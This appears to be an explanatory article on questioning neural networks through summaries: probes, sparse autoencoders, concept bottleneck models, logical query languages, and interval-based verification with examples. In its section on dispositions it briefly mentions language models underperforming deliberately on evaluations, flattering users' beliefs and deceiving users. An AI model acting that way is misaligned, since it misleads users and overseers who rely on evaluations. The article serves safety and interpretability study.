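# Answering safety questions about neural networks from summaries in a limited vocabulary

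## What it means to question a network through a summary

In AI safety, questioning a neural network through a summary means describing the network in simplified form with a fixed set of terms, then answering a safety question from that description. People do this because a trained network is too large to read. Training adjusts a huge set of numbers, called parameters, until the network's outputs fit the examples. Nobody writes down the resulting rules, so an engineer who wants to know whether a network-controlled robot arm can hit its own table has no rule to look up.

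People often call deep neural networks black boxes. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, consider the phrase slightly wrong, since anyone with access can look at every parameter and researchers understand the arithmetic. But researchers don't know how the millions or billions of numbers relate to the concepts they care about. In a simple model that predicts salary from age and years of schooling, one parameter multiplies age and another multiplies schooling, so a person can easily see which counts for more. The parameters of a deep network don't match up one-to-one with concepts in this way.

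### Inside the network

The subject network is the network under investigation, and it is made up of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using its parameters, and passes a new list to the next layer. The list a layer computes for a given input is its activation. In an image classifier, activations track lines in the early layers, textures in the middle layers, and whole objects in the late layers.

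Most language models use a design called the transformer, which splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector for each token, called the residual stream, through all the layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of every layer up to that point. Each layer takes its input from the sum and adds its output to it, and that output stays there unless a later layer cancels it. All the layers communicate through this stream, so it is an obvious part of the network to examine. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

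The individual entries of an activation vector don't mean much. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the whole residual stream, adjust the matrices around it to match, and leave the model's behavior unchanged. So researchers look at directions instead, which are fixed patterns across all the entries. Their working assumption is that a concept corresponds to a direction, its strength to how far the activation extends along that direction, and two concepts together to the sum of their vectors. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, find good support for the claim that some concepts work this way. In some models, however, not all concepts do. A vocabulary made only of directions may therefore lack a term for something the network represents.

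A linear probe is the simplest tool for finding a direction. An investigator collects inputs, labels each one for a concept (say, "contains a pedestrian"), records the activations $a$, and fits a vector $w$ and a number $b$ so that $w \cdot a + b$ is high when the concept is present and low when it is absent. The vector $w$ is the candidate direction. Probes find only concepts that the investigator has labeled. They also detect correlation, so a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output, as Sharkey and colleagues stress. A pedestrian probe may be detecting zebra crossings, or it may have found real information about pedestrians that the network never uses.

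A sparse autoencoder is a small two-layer network that learns, without labelled examples, to approximate each activation as a combination of a few directions. Its encoder turns an activation $a$ into a long list of strengths $f$, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder computes an approximation $\hat{a} = Df$, where each column of the matrix $D$ is one direction. Training brings $\hat{a}$ close to $a$ while keeping $f$ sparse. The list can be much longer than the activation, which matters because networks seem to represent more concepts in a layer than the layer has dimensions, a hypothesis called superposition. After training, a person or a language model inspects what makes each direction active and names it, which produces a concept dictionary.

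The reconstruction is imperfect, and the loss can be large. Sharkey and colleagues report an experiment in which researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder with 16 million entries. The patched model predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's training compute. The autoencoder's dictionary had no labels for much of what the model was using.

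### Summaries and queries

A summary maps a network, or one of its activations, to a set of statements in a fixed vocabulary. A query is a question answered from those statements alone.

In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, a study from the mid-1990s, Thrun trained a network to predict where the tip of a five-jointed robot arm would end up. He then extracted rules from the network that sorted joint positions into SAFE (tip above the table) and UNSAFE. Under one rule, the arm is SAFE if the second joint is at no more than 90.5 degrees and the third at no more than 27.3 degrees. Suppose an operator whose arm meets both conditions asks whether it is safe to swing the base joint. The rule sets no limit on that joint, so the operator can conclude from the rule alone, without running the network, that any angle is safe.

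Let $S$ be the summary map. It follows from the definition that if two activations $a$ and $a'$ have the same summary, $S(a) = S(a')$, then every query gets the same answer for both, however they differ. If one precedes a harmless output and the other a dangerous one, rewording the question will not distinguish them. The same holds for two networks with the same summary. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, deliberately built image models with this property. Their knee x-ray model first predicts ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and then grades arthritis from those ten values only. Two x-rays with the same ten predicted values get the same grade, whatever else the pictures show. This is acceptable for grading arthritis but would be a poor way to look for a tumour.

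### Three kinds of safety question

Take a car that uses a neural network to decide when to brake.

A regulator might ask whether the network can *ever* command the car to speed up with a person ten metres ahead. The question concerns all inputs within some stated range, so the summary has to cover every one of them. Omitting a single combination, such as low sun, a wet road and a child on a scooter, can make a "no" wrong. But the summary can be crude. It doesn't have to explain anything, and including some combinations that never arise does little harm.

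A monitoring system in the same car has to answer a narrower question, which is whether the network has registered the person stepping off the kerb now. A summary of one activation is enough for this, and even complete information about what happens on other roads would not help. The summary has to arrive quickly, use a vocabulary that contains something like "person", and be right about this case.

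Another buyer might wonder whether the car drives more carefully on a test track. This is a question about a disposition, a tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions. A disposition can exist for years without showing, so a summary of this morning's activations may contain no trace of it. Learning that the car *can* drive carelessly on some input doesn't answer the question, because most cars can. The buyer needs a summary with a term for the condition ("this is a test") and some reason to think that the condition changes the driving, which is a causal claim. Many current worries about language models have this form. Sharkey and colleagues list deliberate underperformance on evaluations, answers tailored to a user's beliefs, and deception of users.

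A summary that suits one of these questions can be useless for another, and even questions about the same car can need answers of different strength. Bayani and Mitsch (2020) describe *Fanoos*, a system for questioning learned controllers, and note that one may need a formal guarantee that a car always avoids collisions but only need to know that it usually drives slowly when its battery is low.

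### Soundness, misses and false alarms

A summary can miss a real problem, or it can raise a false alarm by showing a problem that does not exist. For questions about a single input, an investigator can count both kinds of error over many labelled cases and decide whether the rates are tolerable. When the question is whether something can ever happen, a single miss can make the answer wrong, so the summary needs to be sound, meaning that it misses no real problems.

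Let $R$ be the set of all input–output pairs that the subject network produces for inputs within the stated bounds. Let $\hat{R}$ be the set of pairs that the summary allows, and $B$ the set of pairs that would count as dangerous. The summary is sound if somebody has proved that

$$R \subseteq \hat{R}.$$

It follows that if $\hat{R}$ and $B$ have no member in common, then $R$ and $B$ have none either, so the network never produces a pair in $B$. But $\hat{R}$ may overlap with $B$ only in pairs that the network never produces, and the result is then a false alarm. Soundness rules out misses but doesn't limit false alarms, so a summary that allows every pair is sound even though it provides no information about the network.

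If the inclusion fails, $\hat{R}$ leaves out some part of $R$. Even if that part is small, it could contain all the dangerous pairs, and the summary would look the same as if there were none. Testing on more inputs can make it more believable that dangerous pairs are rare, but it can't show that there are none unless the tests cover every input, and a layer unit with $n$ on-off inputs already has $2^n$ input combinations.

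Each of Thrun's rules, for example, came with a proof, but the collection still had gaps. The first 1,000 rules covered 61.6% of the space of joint positions, and 10,000 rules covered 84.4%. The uncovered positions lay mostly near the boundary between SAFE and UNSAFE, where an operator would most want an answer. If the operator treats every uncovered position as unknown, the summary remains sound because it allows both outcomes there. That guarantee no longer holds if the operator assumes a position is safe because no UNSAFE rule covers it.

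Another limit is that the rules are proved about the network rather than the arm itself. Thrun's network learned the arm's geometry from 8,192 examples and was only fairly accurate. Where the network is wrong about the arm, the arm can hit the table even in a position that a correctly proved rule classifies as SAFE.

### Grounds for trusting a summary

Three kinds of evidence can support a summary's answers: proof, agreement with the subject network in tests, and success on cases with known answers. They justify different degrees of confidence.

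Answering "never" requires a proof, and Thrun's method shows how one can work. To prove that every position in a region is SAFE, the method assumes that some position there is not. It then assigns each unit of the network an interval of possible values and keeps shrinking the intervals by linear programming. If the intervals become contradictory, no counterexample exists and the rule holds. Because the method treats the layers separately, its intervals are wider than necessary, and it fails to confirm some true rules. Thrun also doubted that anyone would find a way to turn arbitrary networks into compact and accurate rules, and wrote that "neural networks are their own best description". This doubt concerned complex networks in general, whereas the network in the robot-arm experiment had only five hidden units.

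Where proof is not feasible, an investigator can compare the summary's predictions with what the subject network does. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) distinguishes accuracy, which is agreement with the truth, from fidelity, which is agreement with the network. If the network makes a mistake and the summary gives the right answer instead, accuracy rises but fidelity falls. The summary is then worse for safety purposes, because it hides the error the investigator was looking for. A more demanding test is to change an activation deliberately and see whether the network's behaviour shifts as the summary predicts. A summary that passes both sorts of test is faithful, at least on the inputs tried. However, Sharkey and colleagues describe work on partial descriptions of language models that matched the full model well on average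 over a task but poorly on individual examples. Such a description might help with a question about general tendencies, but it should not be used to run the monitor in the car.

The remaining ground for trusting an answer is the method's track record. Researchers build a network whose inner workings they already know, for instance by compiling a simple program into its weights, or train a hidden behaviour into an ordinary model (a planted behaviour). They then count how often the method finds what they put there. For dispositions this is often the best evidence available, since nobody can observe a model under every condition in which a tendency might show. But a method that finds what researchers planted may do worse on what training produced by accident, and Sharkey and colleagues warn that work on small toy models may not carry over to the settings that matter for safety.

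### A short history

El Mekkaoui and colleagues date the first method for extracting rules from a neural network to 1988. Many papers followed in the 1990s. Interest then declined, possibly because interest in neural networks did, but it has recently revived. Of the 81 methods in their review, 78 describe the whole network and only three explain single decisions. Models that predict named concepts on the way to an answer existed by 2009, but ordinary networks soon became more accurate. Koh and colleagues revived the idea in 2020 with concept bottleneck models, which were roughly as accurate as ordinary networks on x-rays and nearly as accurate on bird photographs. The following year, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, 2021) found that the named concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input image. Research on these models continues, and *Measuring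 What Matters* (2026) offers synthetic benchmarks for it. Meanwhile, attention has moved to language models and to readers, which are models trained to answer questions about another model from its activations or from a summary of them. In *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025), Huang, Choi and colleagues trained a reader that receives only a short list of active concepts. In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the Jacobian lens, which turns an activation into a list of words. Both methods summarise one activation at a time, whereas most of the older rule extractors tried to describe the network on all its inputs.

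## Choosing the vocabulary and writing the question in it

An investigator can use a summary to answer only the questions its vocabulary has terms for, so they have to choose the vocabulary before building anything. Most vocabularies come from experts, training data or the subject network's own tokens. The source affects how the investigator knows what a word means and how they would notice that one is missing.

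With an expert vocabulary, people fix the meanings in advance. For the knee x-ray model, somebody labelled images for bone spurs and the model had to match those labels. People also define the predicates in Fanoos. In a learned vocabulary, the directions are found first and named afterwards, so each label is a guess about what a direction's examples have in common. The guess can be poor because, as Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concept frustration*, one learned feature often mixes several meanings. The Jacobian lens takes its words from the tokens the model already reads and writes. Nobody defines these for the investigator, who has to work out which sense of a word such as "bank" applies.

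The three kinds also need different checks for coverage. For an expert list, the usual check is to compare a model restricted to the listed concepts with an unrestricted one. A drop in accuracy suggests that the list omits something useful, but the check fails if the concept values carry information beyond the concepts themselves, which is common. For a learned dictionary, the reconstruction error measures how much of the activation the dictionary fails to capture, but not what the missing part represented. A token vocabulary is fixed from the start and may have no entry for a concept that takes a whole phrase to express.

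When the vocabulary lacks a word for something, the summary doesn't show that anything is missing. Suppose a car's vocabulary includes "person" and "bicycle" but not "wheelchair". The summary of a scene with a wheelchair user might contain "bicycle", or neither term, and either way it would look like an ordinary summary of some other scene. So the absence of a warning is informative only if the vocabulary has a term for the danger.

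### Queries in first-order logic

Logic supplies another kind of vocabulary, with few terms and exact meanings. *Query languages for neural networks* (Grohe, Standke and colleagues, 2024) borrows the idea of a query language from databases. Someone with a table of employees can look up Anne's salary, but can also ask how many people earn less than Anne, or whether any two earn the same. Running a network on one input is like looking up Anne's salary. The researchers wanted a language for the other kinds of question, and compared two candidates. One works from the network's input–output function and the other from its full set of weights. Both descriptions are exact, so when a question can't be expressed, the limitation is in the language.

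The networks are feedforward, with ReLU units. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and a constant called the bias, then replaces a negative total with zero, so a total $z$ becomes $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. The output unit leaves its total unchanged.

The black-box language is first-order logic over the real numbers. Its formulas use arithmetic, comparison, "and", "or", "not", and the quantifiers $\forall$ ("for every number") and $\exists$ ("there is a number"). It also has a symbol $F$ for the function the network computes, but no terms for anything inside the network. Suppose a braking network takes the distance $x$ to the nearest person in metres and the car's speed $v$ in metres per second, and outputs an acceleration. A regulator who wants to know that the car never speeds up with a person within ten metres can write

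$$\forall x\,\forall v\,\big(0 \le x \le 10 \,\wedge\, 0 \le v \le 40 \;\rightarrow\; F(x,v) \le 0\big).$$

Grohe and colleagues also give a formula for robustness, the property that small changes to an input $a$ cause only small changes in the output:

$$\forall x\,\big(d(x,a) < \varepsilon \;\rightarrow\; |F(x) - F(a)| < \delta\big).$$

Here $x$ and $a$ are whole lists of input values and $d$ is a distance between them. Another of their formulas picks out the input nearest to $a$ that gets a particular result. Their example is a rejected loan applicant who wants to know the smallest change that would bring approval:

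$$F(x) > 0.9 \,\wedge\, \forall y\,\big(F(y) > 0.9 \;\rightarrow\; d(x,a) \le d(y,a)\big).$$

If the threshold marks danger instead of approval, the same formula finds the dangerous situation closest to the one the car is in now.

With a suitable distance, such as the sum of absolute differences, all three formulas are linear, meaning they never multiply two variables together. The braking and robustness formulas also use only "for every" quantifiers, all placed at the front. Many properties that engineers verify in networks have this form, and linear programming techniques can handle them.

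However, the language has terms for numbers but not for people. If the braking network takes camera pixels as input, the regulator first has to define "person" as a formula over pixels, which nobody knows how to do. The specification language Con_spec avoids this by adding terms for visual concepts.

The white-box language, FO(SUM), is first-order logic with sums. It treats the network as a graph with numbers attached. Variables range over the network's units, $E(x,y)$ means that a connection runs from $x$ to $y$, $w(x,y)$ is the weight of that connection, and $b(x)$ is a unit's bias. A formula can add up a quantity over any set of units it can define. For a network with one input, one hidden layer and one output, this formula is true exactly when the output on the input value $val$ is positive:

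$$0 < b(\mathrm{out}) + \sum_{x:\,E(\mathrm{in},x)} w(x,\mathrm{out}) \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}\big(w(\mathrm{in},x)\cdot val + b(x)\big).$$

Unlike the black-box language, FO(SUM) can also express questions about how the network is built, such as whether the first hidden layer has more than a million neurons. *Query Languages for Machine-Learning Models* (Grohe, 2026) gives a query for all the "useless" connections, those whose removal would leave the output on a given input unchanged.

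FO(SUM) has no way to write "for every real number", because its variables stand only for units. That might seem to rule out any question containing "never", but a small case shows a way around it. Take the one-input network again. A hidden unit $u$ contributes nothing on one side of the point $t_u = -b(u)/w(\mathrm{in},u)$ and a straight line on the other. The graph of the whole network therefore consists of straight segments that can bend only at these points. On a straight segment the highest value is at an end. To confirm that the output never exceeds a limit $c$ for inputs between $l$ and $r$, it is enough to check $l$, $r$ and the bends between them:

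$$F(l) \le c \,\wedge\, F(r) \le c \,\wedge\, \forall u\,\big(E(\mathrm{in},u) \wedge l \le t_u \le r \;\rightarrow\; F(t_u) \le c\big).$$

Each $F(\cdot)$ here stands for the right-hand side of the previous formula, with $val$ replaced by the value in brackets. The question covers infinitely many inputs, but it is now written as a finite list of checks.

### What the languages can express, and at what cost

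The main theorem of the 2024 paper extends this trick. For any fixed depth and number of inputs, FO(SUM) can express every linear query that the black-box language can. FO(SUM) resembles SQL, the standard database language, so Grohe and colleagues paraphrase the result as "SQL can verify neural networks". The proof divides the input space into regions on which the network's function is linear, then replaces "for every input" with "for every region". At fixed depth, FO(SUM) can also express some questions about the function that the black-box language can't, such as what its integral over a range is.

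The limit on depth is essential. A query is *model-agnostic* if it gets the same answer for any two networks that compute the same function, however differently they are built. For example, whether the car ever speeds up near a person is a model-agnostic query, but whether the network has more than a million neurons is not. If the depth is unknown, the only model-agnostic yes-or-no queries that FO(SUM) can express are those with the same answer for every network, because an FO(SUM) formula can only express local properties of the graph. Replacing a connection with a long chain of connections of weight 1 leaves the function unchanged but puts the connected parts too far apart for the formula to relate them.

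When the network's depth is fixed, answering a query takes little computation, at least in theory. Grohe reports that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can evaluate any fixed FO(SUM) query. He finds this remarkable because the corresponding problem for Boolean circuits is already hard at depth three. But this result assumes that the query stays the same as the network grows, so it doesn't account for the length of the formula. A network with more layers or inputs needs a new formula, and an image classifier has thousands of inputs.

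To remove the limit on depth, Grohe, Standke and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive querying of neural networks via weighted structures*, added recursion. In the extended language, IFP(SUM), a query can define a value for every unit in terms of the values of earlier units:

$$g(u) \leftarrow b(u) + \sum_{v:\,E(v,u)} w(v,u)\cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(g(v)),$$

with $g(u)$ equal to the input value at an input unit. At first $g$ is undefined everywhere else. Each round fills in the units whose predecessors already have values, and the process stops when nothing changes. One short rule now evaluates a network of any depth.

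Unrestricted recursion can take too long to compute, however. A rule that squares the previous value at each step, starting from 2, reaches $2^{2^n}$ after $n$ steps, a number too long to write down in reasonable time. The *scalar* fragment avoids this by forbidding multiplication of two recursively defined values and division by such a value. Any fixed query in this fragment can be answered in time polynomial in the size of the network. The fragment can also express every model-agnostic query computable in polynomial time, provided the network's weights stay within a polynomial bound after units that do the same job are merged. Without that condition, even full IFP(SUM) can't express some easily computed queries, such as whether the network's output on the input 1 is an even natural number.

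The most important result for safety is Grohe and colleagues' proof that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network ever produces a nonzero output, even when it has one input and one output. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists (the conjecture P ≠ NP). The proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. It encodes these values as the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1 and constructs a network that tests the formula on them.

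"Does the output ever exceed the limit?" is at least as hard to answer as whether the output is ever nonzero. A fast method for the first question would also answer the second, because one could apply it with a limit of zero to the network and to a copy with the sign of its output flipped. The scalar fragment therefore can't express such questions for networks of arbitrary depth unless P = NP. It is not known whether full IFP(SUM) can, and the authors conjecture that there are linear black-box queries it can't express. The 2024 paper had described black-box queries as computable in polynomial time "in principle", but the newer theorem implies that this can't hold for unlimited depth unless P = NP. Repeatedly transforming the whole graph is a more powerful method that can express every linear black-box query at any depth, but the authors call it something of a "nuclear option" because it amounts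 to a general programming language.

NP-hardness is a worst-case result, so a particular trained network may be much easier to check. These theorems also cover only feedforward networks, and the paper lists transformers among the models still to be studied.

Arenas and co-authors proposed an earlier language in 2021, a logic for querying models whose features are all true or false. A single query in it can apply to models with any number of features, whereas the black-box language over the reals needs a separate $F$ for each number of inputs. Grohe and colleagues describe this line of work as concerning Boolean decision trees, and say that investigators can evaluate the queries with SAT solvers, programs built for problems like 3-SAT. The logic has no terms for weights or real-valued inputs, so it suits a tree that decides loans from yes-or-no answers better than a network that brakes a car.

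### When the vocabulary lacks the concept that matters

An investigator using an exact language can prove that some questions cannot be expressed in it. A list of named concepts allows no such proof, and Parisini and colleagues looked for a way to detect that a concept is missing. In their example, a traveller who believes the Earth is flat navigates by distance to the North Pole and distance to the South Pole, and expects one to rise as the other falls. Diving into the ocean brings the traveller closer to both poles at once. The expected relation between the two distances fails because the dive changes depth, a concept missing from the traveller's vocabulary.

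The authors call this concept frustration, and their test looks for clashing signs. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the directions of two named concepts and $d$ a direction that a sparse autoencoder has learned from the same activations. Let $s$ measure the similarity of two directions on a scale from −1 to 1. The three are frustrated if

$$\operatorname{sign} s(q_1,q_2) \ne \operatorname{sign}\big(s(q_1,d)\cdot s(q_2,d)\big).$$

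For the traveller, the two distances are negatively related to each other, and each is negatively related to depth. The left side is negative and the product on the right is positive, so the two sides don't match.

Ordinary geometric similarity doesn't work well here, because many learned directions have nothing to do with the task. The paper instead trains an unrestricted classifier on the activations and weights each direction by how much it changes that classifier's prediction in uncertain cases. In 50 simulations each of a round and a flat Earth, the weighted score was higher for the round Earth (p = 0.0054), while the unweighted score did not separate the two (p = 0.118).

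They then generated 600 artificial data sets in which they could control how a hidden concept related to the named ones. When it conflicted with them, concept bottleneck models became less accurate at the task and also worse at predicting the named concepts themselves. An unrestricted model did about equally well whether the hidden concept conflicted with the named ones or reinforced them, so the conflict had not made the task harder in itself. For this artificial setting the authors derive the best accuracy that any classifier can reach from the named concepts alone. It has the form

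$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\sqrt{\frac{S}{U}},$$

where $S$ is the part of the task-relevant signal that the named concepts carry, including what they reveal about hidden ones, and $U$ is the part they can't recover, plus noise. As $U$ grows, accuracy falls towards a coin toss.

The tests on real data were smaller. One task was to detect sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines, with positive and negative sentiment as the named concepts and intensity of sentiment left out. The other was to tell gulls from terns in photographs, with white upperparts and gull-like shape named and a solid wing pattern left out. In both tasks, the frustration between the two named concepts fell once the vocabulary included the third (p = 0.0488). This is weak evidence, because the p-value only just passes the usual threshold and comes from ten rounds of cross-validation whose training sets overlap. The triples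 were also already known to conflict when they were chosen.

A safety investigator would face the harder case, in which nobody knows what is missing. A clash of signs would be a good reason to look at the learned direction responsible. But the absence of a clash proves little, because a hidden concept unrelated to the named ones adds to $U$ without causing a clash. For example, if a car's network responds to stickers on road signs, and stickers are unrelated to weather or pedestrians, there is no reason to expect a clash.

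### When a concept carries more than its name

The opposite problem arises when the vocabulary has the right word but the number behind it contains extra information. A concept bottleneck model usually passes on a number for each concept, such as bone spurs, rather than a plain yes or no. Training only requires that the concept can be predicted from this number, so the number can encode other things as well. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that in the worst case it could encode the entire input and still satisfy the training objective. The model computes the grade from the ten numbers, so two x-rays described by the same ten words can get different grades if their numbers differ.

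To measure this leakage, the authors took image collections with many labelled properties, used some as named concepts and hid others. They then estimated how much the model's internal numbers $Z$ reveal about a hidden property $N$ beyond what the true concept labels $C$ already reveal:

$$\frac{H(N \mid C) - H(N \mid C, Z)}{H(N)}.$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A result of 0% means the numbers carry no extra information, and 100% means they remove all the uncertainty.

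On Shapes3D, a collection of artificial images of simple objects, the concept bottleneck model leaked 18.1% about hidden properties that the authors class as relevant to the task, compared with 45.5% for an ordinary network. It also leaked 20.6% about orientation, which is irrelevant to the task. On MPI3D, another collection of object images, the bottleneck model leaked 28.1% and the ordinary network 35.0%. The bottleneck made almost no difference on CIFAR-10, a set of everyday photographs (18.5% and 19.8%), or on bird photographs (3.8% for both).

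On MPI3D, the task was to name an object's shape from concepts that carry little information about shape. The concept bottleneck model got 99.9% right, while two variants that restrict what passes from the concepts to the final prediction got 24.2%. Almost all of the model's success therefore came from information outside its stated vocabulary, although it predicted the named concepts with 100% accuracy. An auditor who checked only whether the concepts were right would have found nothing wrong. The usual coverage check would also have missed the problem, because the model was as accurate as an unrestricted network and the concept list would have seemed complete.

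Leakage also makes it less informative to correct a concept by hand and see what the model does, because the correction overwrites the leaked information along with the concept. In the paper's experiments, correcting several concepts at once sometimes increased the error of the standard models.

Their remedy is an extra training penalty that makes each number predictable from its concept alone. At its strongest setting, the penalty reduced leakage to zero on both artificial datasets of simple scenes, and accuracy on MPI3D fell to 24.9%, about the accuracy that the concepts alone can support. On CIFAR-10, which contains natural photographs, it reduced leakage only from 18.5% to 17.6%.

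### Whether people decide better with a concept list

Even a complete and leak-free list has to help the person reading it. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested this with 705 participants. In one study people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and in the other they classified photographs of sparrows into two species. Some had no help. Others saw only the model's answer, the answer plus six concepts marked as detected or not, or that same display with the option to change a concept and see the answer update. Each participant judged ten items, and the researchers arranged for the model to be wrong on two.

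For the emails, participants without help were right 76% of the time. Those who saw only the model's answer reached 81%, and both groups with concepts reached 83%. The differences among the three assisted groups were not statistically significant, so the concepts added little overall to the answer alone. They did help on emails the model got wrong, where people who could see the concepts but not change them were right 68% of the time, against 55% for people who saw only the answer (p = 0.047). This comparison is the closest to safety work, where the reader's job is to catch the model's mistakes. Even with the concepts in view, people still got about a third of these emails wrong.

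People can disagree about whether an email shows concepts such as "time pressure" and "operational tone". The sparrow concepts, such as "striped chest", are easier to check by eye, but most people don't know the species. Across the two studies, Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept lists improve on both unaided judgement and an answer given without concepts only when people find the task difficult, can easily identify the concepts and actively change them. They also found signs that wrongly detected concepts reduce people's trust in the model.

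## Summaries that cover every possible input

Although "never" questions are NP-hard to answer exactly, a method can be fast and still sound if it sometimes answers "don't know". It computes a set that is larger than the exact set of outputs the subject network can produce, but easier to describe and certain to contain them all. Computer scientists call this abstract interpretation and were already applying it to ordinary programs in the 1970s.

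### Running a network on ranges of numbers

Interval propagation gives a network a range for each input instead of the usual single number, then computes a range for every unit in turn. A list of ranges, one per input, is called a box.

Take a unit with weights $w_i$ and bias $b$, whose inputs lie between $l_i$ and $u_i$. Its total is lowest when every input with a positive weight is at the bottom of its range and every input with a negative weight is at the top:

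$$z_{\min} = b + \sum_{w_i>0} w_i\,l_i + \sum_{w_i<0} w_i\,u_i.$$

Swapping $l_i$ and $u_i$ gives the highest total, $z_{\max}$. ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so the unit's output lies between $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_{\min})$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_{\max})$. That range becomes an input range for the next layer, and the calculation repeats layer by layer up to the network's output.

Here is a small network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, both between 0 and 1:

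$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1).$$

Suppose "output high" means that $y$ is above 1.5, and an investigator wants to know whether the output is ever high. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ lies between −1 and 1, so the first hidden unit lies between 0 and 1, as does the second. Adding the two ranges puts $y$ between 0 and 2, so interval propagation cannot rule out a high output.

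This is a false alarm, because $y$ can reach 2 only if both hidden units equal 1 at once. One equals 1 only when $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, and the other only when $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$. The calculation keeps a range for each unit but doesn't record which values occur together. Bayani and Mitsch describe the same loss of information geometrically. If the values of two hidden units always fall on a diagonal line, the smallest box that contains the line is a whole rectangle, and most of it is pairs the network never produces.

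### Splitting the box

An investigator can remove many false alarms by splitting the input box into pieces and running the calculation on each piece. If the pieces cover the whole box, any dangerous input must be in one of them, so the result is still sound.

Cutting the range of $x_1$ once, at 0.5, is enough to prove that the output is never "high" (above 1.5). In the lower half, $x_1 - x_2$ is at most 0.5 and $x_2 - x_1$ is at most 1, so $y$ is at most 1.5. In the upper half, the two bounds swap, so $y$ is again at most 1.5.

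Cutting $x_2$ at 0.5 as well produces four boxes:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Most that $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ can be | Most that $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$ can be | Limit on $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The limit is now exact, because $y$ does equal 1 when $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$.

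Cutting each input's range once turns one box into $2^n$ boxes for $n$ inputs. Seven inputs give only 128 boxes, but a small colour photograph has thousands of inputs, so programs that check image networks tend to split on the hidden units instead. They treat positive and negative values of a unit's total as separate cases, and in each case the ReLU is a straight line.

Another way to reduce false alarms is to use a better shape than a box. When a total $z$ lies between −1 and 1, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is never above the line $(z+1)/2$. Using that line for both hidden units in the example gives

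$$y \le \frac{x_1 - x_2 + 1}{2} + \frac{x_2 - x_1 + 1}{2} = 1.$$

The inputs cancel, and one pass finds the exact maximum without any cuts, because the limits are still written in terms of $x_1$ and $x_2$ and so preserve the fact that one difference falls when the other rises. Shapes that keep such relationships take more computation. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes two of them, zonotopes and polyhedra, and says that zonotope programs often limit how much detail they track, which makes them faster but less precise. The book also says that abstract interpretation can make "stupid mistakes" when the sets grow far too large, but that it works well in practice.

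Splitting can determine whether a real safety question gets an answer. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for 186 queries about ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The organisers entered a deliberately basic tool, SuperSimple, which uses straight-line limits but never splits. It proved 54 properties. Several tools that do split proved 139 and found counterexamples for the other 47. SuperSimple's limits were too loose to prove 85 of the true properties, and an investigator relying on it would have been left with "don't know" for those.

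### Asking Fanoos a question

The calculations above produce lists of number ranges, and most people would struggle to draw a safety conclusion from several thousand of them. Fanoos translates these ranges into a vocabulary that the user supplies.

The user starts by giving Fanoos the range of every input and a library of predicates, which are named conditions on inputs or outputs, such as "speed is high". People can write predicates by hand or generate them from data, for instance by defining "high" as anything above the 90th percentile. To get a guaranteed answer, the user must supply each predicate as a logical formula, so that a solver can check whether it holds at every point of a box. The published tests use predicates about physical quantities such as angles and speeds, whereas Con_spec applies solver checks to visual concepts.

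Users then choose a question type and fill it in with predicates joined by "and" and "or":

| Question type | What the answer describes | How Fanoos decides |
|---|---|---|
| When do you …? | All inputs that might lead to the named output | Solver |
| What do you do when …? | All outputs that might follow from the named inputs | Solver |
| What are the circumstances in which …? | All input–output pairs that might meet the condition | Solver |
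| Any of these with "usually" | Cases found by random sampling | Sampling |

For a solver question, Fanoos first cuts every input range in half. It then propagates each resulting box through the network to get an output box, and uses the solver to check whether any point in the input and output boxes could satisfy the question. If none could, it discards the box. If some could and the box has reached the user's minimum size, it keeps the box. Otherwise it checks whether every point satisfies the question. If so, it keeps the whole box and just cuts it to the minimum size. If not, it splits the box along its longest side, measured relative to that input's full range, and repeats the procedure on the pieces. It cuts the side into two parts four times out of five and into three otherwise, which Bayani and Mitsch say balances speed and variety.

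If a user asks "when do you output high?" about the small network from before, Fanoos makes the four boxes in the table, finds that $y$ can't exceed 1 in any of them, and discards them all. It returns an empty answer, which proves that the output is never high.

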